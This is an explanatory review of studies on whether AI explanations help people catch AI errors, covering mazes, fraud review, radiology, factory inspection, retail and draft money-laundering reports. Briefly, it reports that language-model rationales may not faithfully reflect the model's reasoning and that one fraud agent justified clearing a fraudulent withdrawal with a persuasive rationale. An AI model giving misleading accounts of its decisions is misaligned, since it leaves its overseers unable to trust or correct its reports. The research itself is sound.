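When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to value property with a model's help, showing them how a directly readable model worked made them worse at detecting its mistakes. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and attribute the result to information overload.

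Alufaisan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 300 online participants who each judged 50 short profiles. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether someone had a high income. On each task, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an if-then rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the other facts were.

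On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people with AI did better than people working alone, with or without the rule. On the reoffending task, where it was right about 69% of the time, neither group with AI did better than people working alone. Adding the rule made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rule didn't significantly change how often they followed either. It also added no meaningful time to their decisions, so many participants may have barely read it. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI were more accurate than the AI, ten without the rule and four with it.

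### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a task about the nutritional content of meals in photographs, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) kept the explanations but changed what participants had to do before they could accept the AI's advice. In one version, participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and in another they had to wait. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these steps reduced overreliance but also made participants less likely to accept the AI's correct answers. Participants did best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a firm that let its reviewers choose the design might get the least effective one.

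Whether such a step is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the invented bank, where 2% of recommendations are wrong, catching one percentage point more of the wrong recommendations saves €4 per review, while overturning one percentage point more of the right ones costs €4.90. If deciding first made analysts reject ten percentage points more of both, the bank would gain €40 and lose €49 per review, before paying for the extra time. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, it would gain €100 and lose about €48.

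By the same arithmetic, explanations that made analysts accept more outputs, both right and wrong, could slightly help a bank whose AI was wrong 2% of the time but badly hurt one whose AI was wrong 5% of the time.

Asking for a judgement first would also let a bank like OCBC see how often its narratives change analysts' minds, and in which direction.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

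Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, even if people don't make it consciously. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it without checking, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting it takes no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking worth the effort when it otherwise wouldn't be.

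The explanations in earlier studies often didn't save people much effort. Reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage, and adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is about as hard as guessing the calories in the meal.

In a hypothetical experiment, an AI picks the exit of a maze and is wrong 20% of the time, and participants earn 50 cents for each right answer. Accepting every answer without checking earns an average of 40 cents per maze. Checking guarantees the full 50 cents, so it is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If solving a hard maze takes effort that a participant values at 20 cents, they will accept the AI's answer when they have no explanation.

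If the AI draws its route, following it takes effort worth only 4 cents. The route is wrong one time in five, and the participant then still has to solve the maze, which adds 4 cents on average. The total of 8 cents is now less than the 10 cents they gain. The other rows change one condition at a time.

| Situation | Gain from making sure (cents) | Effort without the route | Effort with the route | What the participant does |
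| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard maze | 10 | 20 | 8 | Checks only if the route is shown |
| Easy maze | 10 | 2 | 1.4 | Makes sure either way |
| Hard maze, right answer earns 1 cent | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | Accepts unread either way |
| Hard maze, AI wrong 2% of the time | 1 | 20 | 4.4 | Accepts unread either way |

The last row fits Dell'Acqua's model, since even a good explanation may not be enough to make people check when errors are rare.

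Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes of three sizes, each with four possible exits. The AI was simulated. In most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the exit the AI recommended, and the other half also saw a highlighted route to it. When the recommendation was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

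The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Overall accuracy also rose there, so participants can't have offset the gain by rejecting many right answers.

In another experiment, 170 people received the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation and, in the medium and large mazes, more often than people with the highlighted route. The words and the highlighting contained the same information, but the words took much more work to check, so the result is strong evidence that effort matters.

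In an experiment with 114 people working on large mazes, participants also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each right answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance.

The most extreme version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers could mark the errors because they had put them there. If a real system could detect its errors this reliably, it would be better to withhold the wrong answers than to show them with the errors marked.

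Even the ordinary highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because, unlike a feature attribution, it can prove the answer correct. If the route reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right.

### Car prices and job applicants

Feature attributions did not help in a car-pricing experiment published in June 2026. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of the recommendation. The model was 98% accurate in tests, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers.

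On average, participants abandoned about one right answer to follow a wrong recommendation and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following a right one. All of them had decided before seeing the advice, so deciding first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. Matschak and colleagues report correlations that can be used to calculate the effects of the explanations.

| Average per participant, over 12 cars | Without explanations | With explanations |
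| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.85 | 1.14 |

Both differences could be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations make the AI's reasoning seem clearer, which has competing effects. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found its reasoning clearer abandoned fewer right answers (a standardised effect of −0.26). But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to hold it more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning more right answers (+0.21 through trust and +0.22 through responsibility). The net effect was +0.17, towards abandoning more right answers.

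The researchers randomly decided who saw the explanations, but not who found the AI clear or trustworthy. Someone might have found the AI clear and followed it because they already liked AI. Explanations could plausibly have led people to abandon right answers by making the AI seem clearer or more trustworthy, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The verification-cost account fits the main result reasonably well. A person who learns that mileage lowered the estimate still doesn't know what the car is worth, so the explanation makes the estimate hardly any easier to check.

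*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) fits the account less well. It reports an experiment on rating job applicants, using data from 2022. The 218 participants, about 40% of whom had some experience as recruiters, read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw an algorithm's suitability score for each applicant, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100%. Three of the scores were accurate, meaning they matched an earlier assessment by psychology graduate students. The researchers had lowered the other three by 40%.

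Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When a score was inaccurate, the researchers distorted its chart as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, although the CV showed it was above average. Comparing the chart with the CV should therefore have exposed the error.

Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their ratings differed from those scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate scores. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the charts had little effect on how closely they followed the accurate ones. The charts also made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, but didn't make the inaccurate scores more surprising.

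The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. It explained about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the inaccurate scores. Still, the verification-cost account doesn't predict it. If reading a CV was already easy, the charts should have made little difference, and if the charts made errors easier to find, people should have moved further away from the inaccurate scores.

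Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy, or that people may stop looking once they feel they understand. The maze experiments were designed to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by telling participants nothing about the AI's accuracy. The effort of checking can therefore account for explanations that fail to help, but trust may be needed to account for those that do harm.

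### Checking suitcases

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, measured checking directly by letting participants open the bags they were screening. The 280 participants examined X-ray images of 39 bags for weapons and tools, and earned a 15-cent bonus for each correct decision. Opening a bag always showed whether it held a weapon or tool, but took ten seconds of a 30-minute limit. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24.

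Some participants saw a heatmap of the area that had most influenced the AI. Others saw two similar objects from its training images, such as two other knives if it reported a knife. The comparison with people who saw no explanation covers 121 participants. Those who saw similar objects agreed with the AI more often, and this increase did not differ significantly between the periods when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Heatmaps did not significantly change agreement. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how accurate people were or how often they opened bags, so there was no clear sign that explanations made people check less.

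The two kinds of explanation did have different effects when the AI was wrong. Among the 232 participants who saw explanations both before and after the errors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong result were 70% lower with heatmaps than with similar examples. For example, if 20% of people shown similar examples agreed, about 7% of people shown heatmaps would have. This fits the verification-cost account. If the AI mistakes an umbrella for a gun, a heatmap shows people where to look, but pictures of two real guns may make the umbrella look more suspicious.

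The errors were also easy to spot. In a pilot, people without AI got 91% of the bags right, and only one person in the main experiment agreed with the AI on all three errors. Wang and colleagues excluded that person for apparently not understanding or paying attention, although accepting every error is also a sign of overreliance. As with the small mazes, heatmaps couldn't improve much on no explanation because the errors were so easy to spot.

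A heatmap can't point to a knife that the AI has missed, so in those cases participants received only a sentence saying that it had found nothing. Participants who could choose whether to see explanations asked for them less often when the AI missed something and more often when it raised a false alarm. Explanations have the same limit when an analyst reviews a recommendation to close an alert, because the model may have missed the warning sign that matters.

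People who had to request explanations opened more bags during the AI's errors than people who always received them. Having to ask may have kept them alert. But Wang and colleagues left out eight of the 79 people in that group because they hadn't asked for explanations both before and after the errors, so those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares each explanation with the AI's output alone.

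| Experiment | Explanation | Effect on right outputs | Effect on wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | If-then rule | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Highlighted route | Not measured separately, but overall accuracy rose | Fewer accepted |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Route in words | Not measured separately | No clear difference |
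| Matschak and colleagues | SHAP | Slightly more followed, possibly by chance | Slightly more followed, possibly by chance |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Bar chart | Little difference | Ratings stayed closer to them |
| Wang and colleagues | Similar examples | More accepted across all bags | Increase not significantly different |
| Wang and colleagues | Heatmap | No significant difference across all bags | No significant difference across all bags |

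Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant average effect of explanations, but that average combines explanations that work with others that don't. Even on the same mazes, highlighting the route reduced overreliance, while writing it out did not.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. On the income task, people who saw AI predictions with explanations did significantly better than people with no AI. If Alufaisan and colleagues had made only that comparison, they could have credited the explanations with an improvement that the predictions alone can account for. A bank can make the same mistake when it replaces an old system with a new AI that provides explanations. To learn what the explanations add, the bank would have to give some of its analysts the new AI without explanations.

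People can catch errors on easy tasks without help, but on hard tasks an explanation helps only if it makes errors easier to find, and many explanations of hard predictions don't. The car-pricing participants rated the difficulty of their task 5.8 out of 7, and the SHAP explanations gave them no way to look up the price. An explanation that leads straight to the source could save a lawyer a lot of work when checking citations, but a loan officer predicting repayment has no such source to check.

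The stakes also affect how hard participants look for errors. A compliance analyst has much more to lose than 50 cents. But if the chance of finding an error is a tenth of what it was in the mazes, a correct decision has to matter ten times as much to the analyst to justify the same effort.

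## What happens when professionals use explained AI in their own work?

Professionals know what a normal case looks like in their field, so they should spot a bad explanation more easily than online volunteers. In practice, explanations helped them most when the mistake was visible in the material under review, such as a photograph of a faulty circuit board. Explanations did not help fraud analysts, whose job is closest to compliance work.

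### Fraud analysts checking online purchases

A large online retailer uses a model to score every purchase for fraud risk. The system approves purchases with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the doubtful ones to analysts. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three experienced fraud analysts to judge past purchases from the doubtful group. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then also the model's score, and finally a feature attribution as well. The attribution listed the six inputs that most affected the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

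The researchers had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, but only 51% of the time once they saw the score. When explanations were added, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, depending on the attribution method, though the increase could be due to chance. A bank might have concluded from these figures that scores confuse analysts and that explanations partly offset this effect.

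*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same three analysts, under conditions closer to their real job. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, matching the true rate among those the analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions used sham explanations, which listed either random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

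| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Seconds per purchase, 2021 | Seconds per purchase, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction details | 62% | 77% | 36% | 49% | 60 | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 25% | 49% | 45 | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 26–31% | 38–41% | 43–50 | 58–67 |
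| Details, score and sham explanation | – | 81–83% | – | 30–39% | – | 56–62 |

This time the score made analysts more accurate, and the explanations had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because approving every purchase would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated how much revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, and that blocking a legitimate one costs $80 on average, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. Under these assumptions, wrong decisions cost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations. Both this difference and the drop in the share of fraud caught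 could be due to chance, since each condition contained only about 75 frauds, but neither is evidence that explanations helped.

Explanations also slowed the analysts down. The 2022 times include ten minutes for every escalation. Without that allowance, the analysts spent about 44 seconds per purchase with the details alone, 38 with the score, and between 42 and 49 with the score and a real explanation. The score saved time mainly because analysts escalated less often. The explanations did not reduce checking in this experiment, because they gave the analysts more to read, and they did not improve the analysts' performance.

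The analysts' decisions were no worse overall with the sham explanations than with the real ones, even though they noticed that something was wrong with the shams and rated the information on the screen as much poorer. With real explanations, they felt sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score, so a bank that asked them whether explanations helped would have got a positive answer.

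Three analysts is a very small sample, although no others were available to do this work. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the sham explanations last, and may have learned by then to ignore explanations. In later interviews, one analyst described double-checking the explanations, which may have taken more time than a real shift would allow. Another had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in both studies and had no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't work.

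The model was also unsure about these purchases, so the analysts had no confident recommendation to reject. Attributions didn't help with doubtful cases in the experiments, but they might still expose mistakes the model makes confidently.

### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

A clear success came from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave 48 employees photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, along with a picture of a faultless board. Everyone saw an AI quality score out of 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

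In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Again everyone saw a score, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas that most affected the score.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
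| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely both to follow right outputs and to overrule wrong ones. That is true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong outputs when they had heatmaps, though the drop of seven points could be due to chance. Even so, the radiologists' overall accuracy improved only because they accepted more of the AI's right answers, much as in the earlier example of 100 alerts.

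The factory result seems encouraging for anyone who has to find rare errors. The AI's own results imply that it missed two defective boards and wrongly flagged three good ones, an error rate of 2.5%, close to the 2% assumed for the invented bank. Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of those errors. But one board in seven was defective, more than the workers would normally see, and the task took at most 35 minutes, so they didn't have to stay alert through days of faultless boards.

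The AI had already flagged most of the extra defects that workers found with heatmaps. Each worker approved about five defective boards on average without heatmaps, compared with about two with them. The AI's mistakes can account for less than one of the five. In the other cases, the AI's score correctly indicated a defect but the worker approved the board anyway, presumably because they couldn't find anything wrong. The heatmaps mainly reduced underreliance on the AI by showing workers where to find the fault, which the score didn't do.

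Once a heatmap shows an inspector where to look on a circuit board, the inspector can easily confirm that a component is missing by comparing the spot with the reference picture. A radiologist looking straight at a pale patch on an X-ray may still be unsure whether it is a lesion. The heatmap therefore leaves the inspector little to check, but the radiologist still has most of the work to do. This fits the maze experiments, in which an explanation helped when it made an answer much easier to check.

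With the invented bank's costs and error rate, a change like the factory workers' would save about €67 per review, and a change like the radiologists' about €20. But the radiologists' AI was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays. If the bank's AI were also wrong 10% of the time, a change like the radiologists' would cost the bank about €94 per review, because the extra errors reviewers missed would cost more than the bank saved by avoiding unnecessary investigations.

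Two other factory workers approved every board. Senoner and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, though an employer would still have them on the inspection line.

### Retail staff who argued with a simple formula

Some employees at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, decide how much of each product to send to each store. They made worse decisions with an algorithm they could understand, according to *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022).

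*Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article by Brown from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the two systems. For half of the decisions, staff received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, plus promotions and holidays, in ways that were hard to follow. When staff felt very unsure about demand, they accepted more of the model's recommendations. They also did better with the model, even when the two systems themselves performed about equally well. When staff overruled the weighted average, stores ran out of stock more often and revenue fell.

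DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees to find out why. They describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate their understanding of a complex process. For instance, an employee might notice that one rainy week had lowered the average and send extra coats to a store where demand really was falling. With the machine-learning model, staff had no information from which to draw such a conclusion.

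The staff also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. They may have trusted it for that reason, and DeStefano and colleagues think this mattered too. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from hiding the reasoning. If staff's colleagues had helped design the simple formula, staff might have accepted it as well.

A heatmap showed the Siemens inspectors where to look. Tapestry's staff had a sales formula they could dispute, but nobody could check in advance whether any objection was right, because that depended on what customers would buy the following week.

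A reviewer who must detect rare errors needs some of that willingness to argue, but has to use it selectively. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and an analyst rejects 20% of all recommendations without being able to tell right from wrong. The analyst catches a fifth of the errors, and 49 of every 50 rejections are mistakes. Giving this analyst an opaque system that discourages objections would improve the average result, as it did at Tapestry, but would let every error through. That is acceptable for a shop whose worst mistake is an empty shelf, but not for a bank if one of the errors costs €20 million.

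Clearer information worked better at Zara, another fashion company, where managers set prices with the help of a recommendation tool. According to IESE Business School, the managers who had most often overridden the tool followed it more after Zara gave them feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret. The feedback showed managers more clearly how their own decisions had turned out, but the tool's reasoning was as hard to see as before.

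### Radiologists who questioned an AI without explanations

People can also examine an AI output closely when it comes with no reasons. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large American hospital making more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. Three departments used AI tools to assess lung cancer, breast cancer and the bone age of slow-growing children. The radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs and never came with an explanation.

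The lung specialists took these differences seriously. When the tool circled a spot on a scan, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, followed the tissue through neighbouring images and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist examined three circled spots he had not noted, then dismissed one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought. The breast specialists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. They usually glanced at the areas the tool had marked and dismissed them. The bone-age specialists had been enthusiastic about their tool, but they didn't investigate its results in depth either.

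The circles showed the lung specialists where to look, roughly as a heatmap would. Lebovitz and colleagues still call the tool opaque, because it gave no reason for choosing that spot. The lung specialists evidently could manage without a reason, since they had a detailed scan to explore and were willing to spend the extra time. The breast specialists also knew where to look, but they had less time, fewer views of the tissue, and the harder problem of deciding whether an abnormality was dangerous. An explanation might have helped them, but they would have had to read it within their three minutes.

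Time pressure made the breast specialists dismiss the AI, whereas the usual fear is that busy reviewers will approve everything. Zara's managers were also more likely to depart from their tool's prices when they had too many recommendations to check. A low acceptance rate, like a high one, can therefore be a sign of careless review.

Lebovitz and colleagues could not establish which department made better use of its AI, because the hospital did not get full feedback on patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back to check an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged from the new images that the area was harmless. The AI may have been right not to mark it, but only the patient's long-term health could confirm that. The lung specialists felt more certain after questioning the AI, but this does not prove that their diagnoses improved.

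### Ten clinicians, very different responses

The same explanation can push people in opposite directions, even within a single profession. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine British sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without AI, 65 with an AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of images from the AI's training data, such as an image of a 30-week fetus.

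The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. Participants also became slightly more confident, but the explanations did not significantly change how much they trusted the AI or how closely they followed it.

Individual participants varied widely around those averages. One agreed with the AI on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time, with or without explanations. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so copying it was a good way to get a low error, but a reviewer who always copies the AI catches none of its errors.

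Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that predicted who would benefit, including age, experience and attitude to AI, but with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong pattern. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them did tend to have improved, whereas the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions. The sonographers were also not used to estimating age by eye, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

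If a bank with ten analysts introduced AI explanations and its average catch rate stayed the same, five analysts might have improved while the other five got worse. The bank would have to measure each analyst separately to find out.

### Which results apply to compliance work?

Compliance tasks can differ from each other as much as inspecting circuit boards differs from predicting handbag sales. The table matches four compliance tasks to the studies by how easily the reviewer can find the right answer.

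| Compliance task | Where the right answer lies | When the reviewer learns it | Closest study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking an AI's figures against an invoice in an audit | In the document | At once | Siemens factory |
| Reviewing a doubtful card payment | Partly hidden, but the customer can be asked | When the cardholder disputes it | Fraud analysts |
| Deciding on a loan | In the future | After months or years, or never if the bank refuses | Tapestry |
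| Closing a money-laundering alert | Often outside the bank's files | After years, if ever | Fraud analysts, but with less feedback |

The auditor has the most to gain from an explanation. If software highlights the invoice line a figure came from, the auditor can compare the two within seconds, as the inspectors compared a board with the reference picture. Heatmaps on scanned passports could help in the same way if the forgery leaves visible signs.

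An attribution is much less useful to someone reviewing a money-laundering alert. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their model relied on signals the analysts would have noticed anyway, so its score added little. The attribution then repeated data already on the screen. OCBC's analysts found written narratives helpful, and these may be easier to use than a list of six inputs. But the retailer's analysts also felt better informed with explanations, even though they became slower and caught no more fraud.

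Feedback may matter as much as the design of the explanation. The fraud analysts pointed out that they normally get regular reviews of their performance and of particular cases they got wrong, which the experiment did not provide. Such feedback might have taught them when an attribution was worth reading. Money-laundering analysts seldom get it, so they would have trouble learning this from experience. Lenders get only partial feedback, because they see which approved borrowers default but never whether the people they refused would have repaid.

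Missed errors also cost more in much compliance work. By Amarasinghe and colleagues' figures, approving a fraudulent purchase costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a legitimate one of the same value, while at the invented bank a missed error costs 40 times as much as a wrongly overturned recommendation. If the fall in the share of fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, was real, it would matter far more to the bank than to the retailer.

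The fraud analysts, inspectors and clinicians in the experiments judged past purchases or stored images, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. The staff at Tapestry and Zara and the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed made live decisions, but only the radiologists' mistakes could lead to a death. One lung specialist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when the radiologist is still responsible. A breast specialist said that an AI result of "normal" was no reason to skip a biopsy if something looked worrying.

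Anti-money-laundering analysts who expect personal blame may reason in the same way. They would act on an AI's reasons for suspicion but still search the whole file before closing an alert, however good the AI's reasons for closing it. That would protect the catch rate, but the bank would save little time on the alerts it most wants to close quickly.

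## Do written reasons and sources from language models make checking easier?

Unlike the attributions and heatmaps that the fraud analysts and factory inspectors used, a language model's written reasons can make a case for its output. In the experiments below, these reasons either led people to accept more of the model's answers, including wrong ones, or made no clear difference. Sources helped people catch errors, though many people never opened them.

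### Where written reasons come from

A language model generates a written rationale word by word, just as it generates the answer. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the reasons can come before the answer, after it or together with it. They can also include information that was never in the input, such as a payment that never took place, whereas a feature attribution is calculated and can only rank the inputs the model had.

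Researchers can't directly observe a language model's reasoning, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In one common test, they add a word to the input. If the answer changes, a faithful rationale should mention that word. Suppose a model recommends closing an alert, but recommends reporting it when researchers add "cash" to the payment description. A rationale that mentions only the size of the payment fails the test.

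Researchers run similar tests on chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. They put a hint in the question and see whether the steps mention it. But Sun cites work from 2026 suggesting that leaving out the hint may only mean the steps are incomplete. Other researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and see whether its answer changes. That test has problems too, because unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score a lot.

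In 2026 Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one faithfulness test and found that the improvement didn't consistently carry over to other tests. A vendor that advertises a high faithfulness score may therefore have shown only that its model does well on the test it used.

Users often assume that a language model's written reasons faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine believed its responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

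For checking a single output, faithfulness matters less than whether the reasons lead to something the reviewer can look up. A lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists and supports the argument without knowing why the model chose it. Faithfulness matters much more when someone is looking for a fault in the system, such as discrimination by a credit model whose rationales mention only income.

A rationale can also make a bad decision look well founded, as it did when Sharma's agent cleared the fraudulent withdrawal. The two largest attributions had both pointed towards fraud, and the agent had been instructed to treat the classifier's output as the strongest single signal.

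Sharma describes the agent's rationales as "a source of misplaced confidence", but the experiment evaluated only the software, and no analyst read the rationales. It therefore doesn't show whether they would have convinced an analyst, or whether an analyst would have noticed the attributions and overruled the agent. Sharma suggests using such an agent to collect and organise evidence rather than make decisions, and acknowledges that analysts would have to test whether this helps.

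### A draft report with and without records

Suppose a language model drafts a suspicious activity report about the invented customer from the first section, who received several large payments and quickly sent most of the money on.

> Between 2 and 6 March, the customer received €48,200 in five payments from people with no apparent connection to them. The customer sent on €41,100, or 96% of the money, within six hours of receiving it, including €15,000 to a country they had never sent money to before. This pattern is consistent with moving the proceeds of fraud.

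A reviewer who has only this text can check whether it is consistent. It gives €41,100 as 96% of €48,200, but it is 85%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, and the text doesn't show which. To check anything else, the reviewer has to search the account, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

Now suppose the bank's software links each claim to the records behind it.

| Claim | Linked record | What the reviewer can establish |
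| --- | --- | --- |
| €48,200 arrived in five payments | The five incoming payments | They add up to €42,800, so the draft has two digits the wrong way round |
| 96% left within six hours | The outgoing payments, with times | This is true of the corrected total |
| €15,000 went to a new country | That payment | The destination is right, but one payment can't show where earlier ones went |
| The senders had no apparent connection to the customer | The senders' names | One sender has the customer's surname, so the claim is doubtful |
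| The pattern is consistent with fraud | None | The reviewer has to judge this |

The reviewer can now correct the total within about a minute and knows that two other claims need more work. The citation in the third row is genuine but doesn't fully support its claim. Torres and colleagues also found this problem in their system.

Links are much less useful for finding what the draft leaves out. If the customer's file contains a contract for a flat abroad but the draft never mentions it, no link will lead to the contract. The reviewer could open every linked record and still report a customer who was buying a home. Torres and colleagues require the system to list contradicting and missing evidence separately, which could help, but only if the system finds the contract.

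### Explanations, sources or both

Links also don't help reviewers who never open them. After the think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 online participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta gave them an answer, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to websites, both or neither.

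| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came with neither explanations nor sources, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the justification for wrong answers 5.5 out of 7, the same as for right ones, so they apparently couldn't tell good reasons from bad. Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

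Sources made participants less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers, but it raised agreement with right answers, which matters more when the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 74% of the questions correctly with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. A firm that mainly wants to catch errors might still prefer sources alone, since participants caught 32% of the wrong answers with sources alone and 23% with both.

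Even with sources alone, participants missed about two thirds of the errors, and 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but opened none. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful, and they spent about twice as long on each question. The test was also favourable because the sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. In practice, sources can be invented, and lawyers have been penalised for citing cases that didn't exist.

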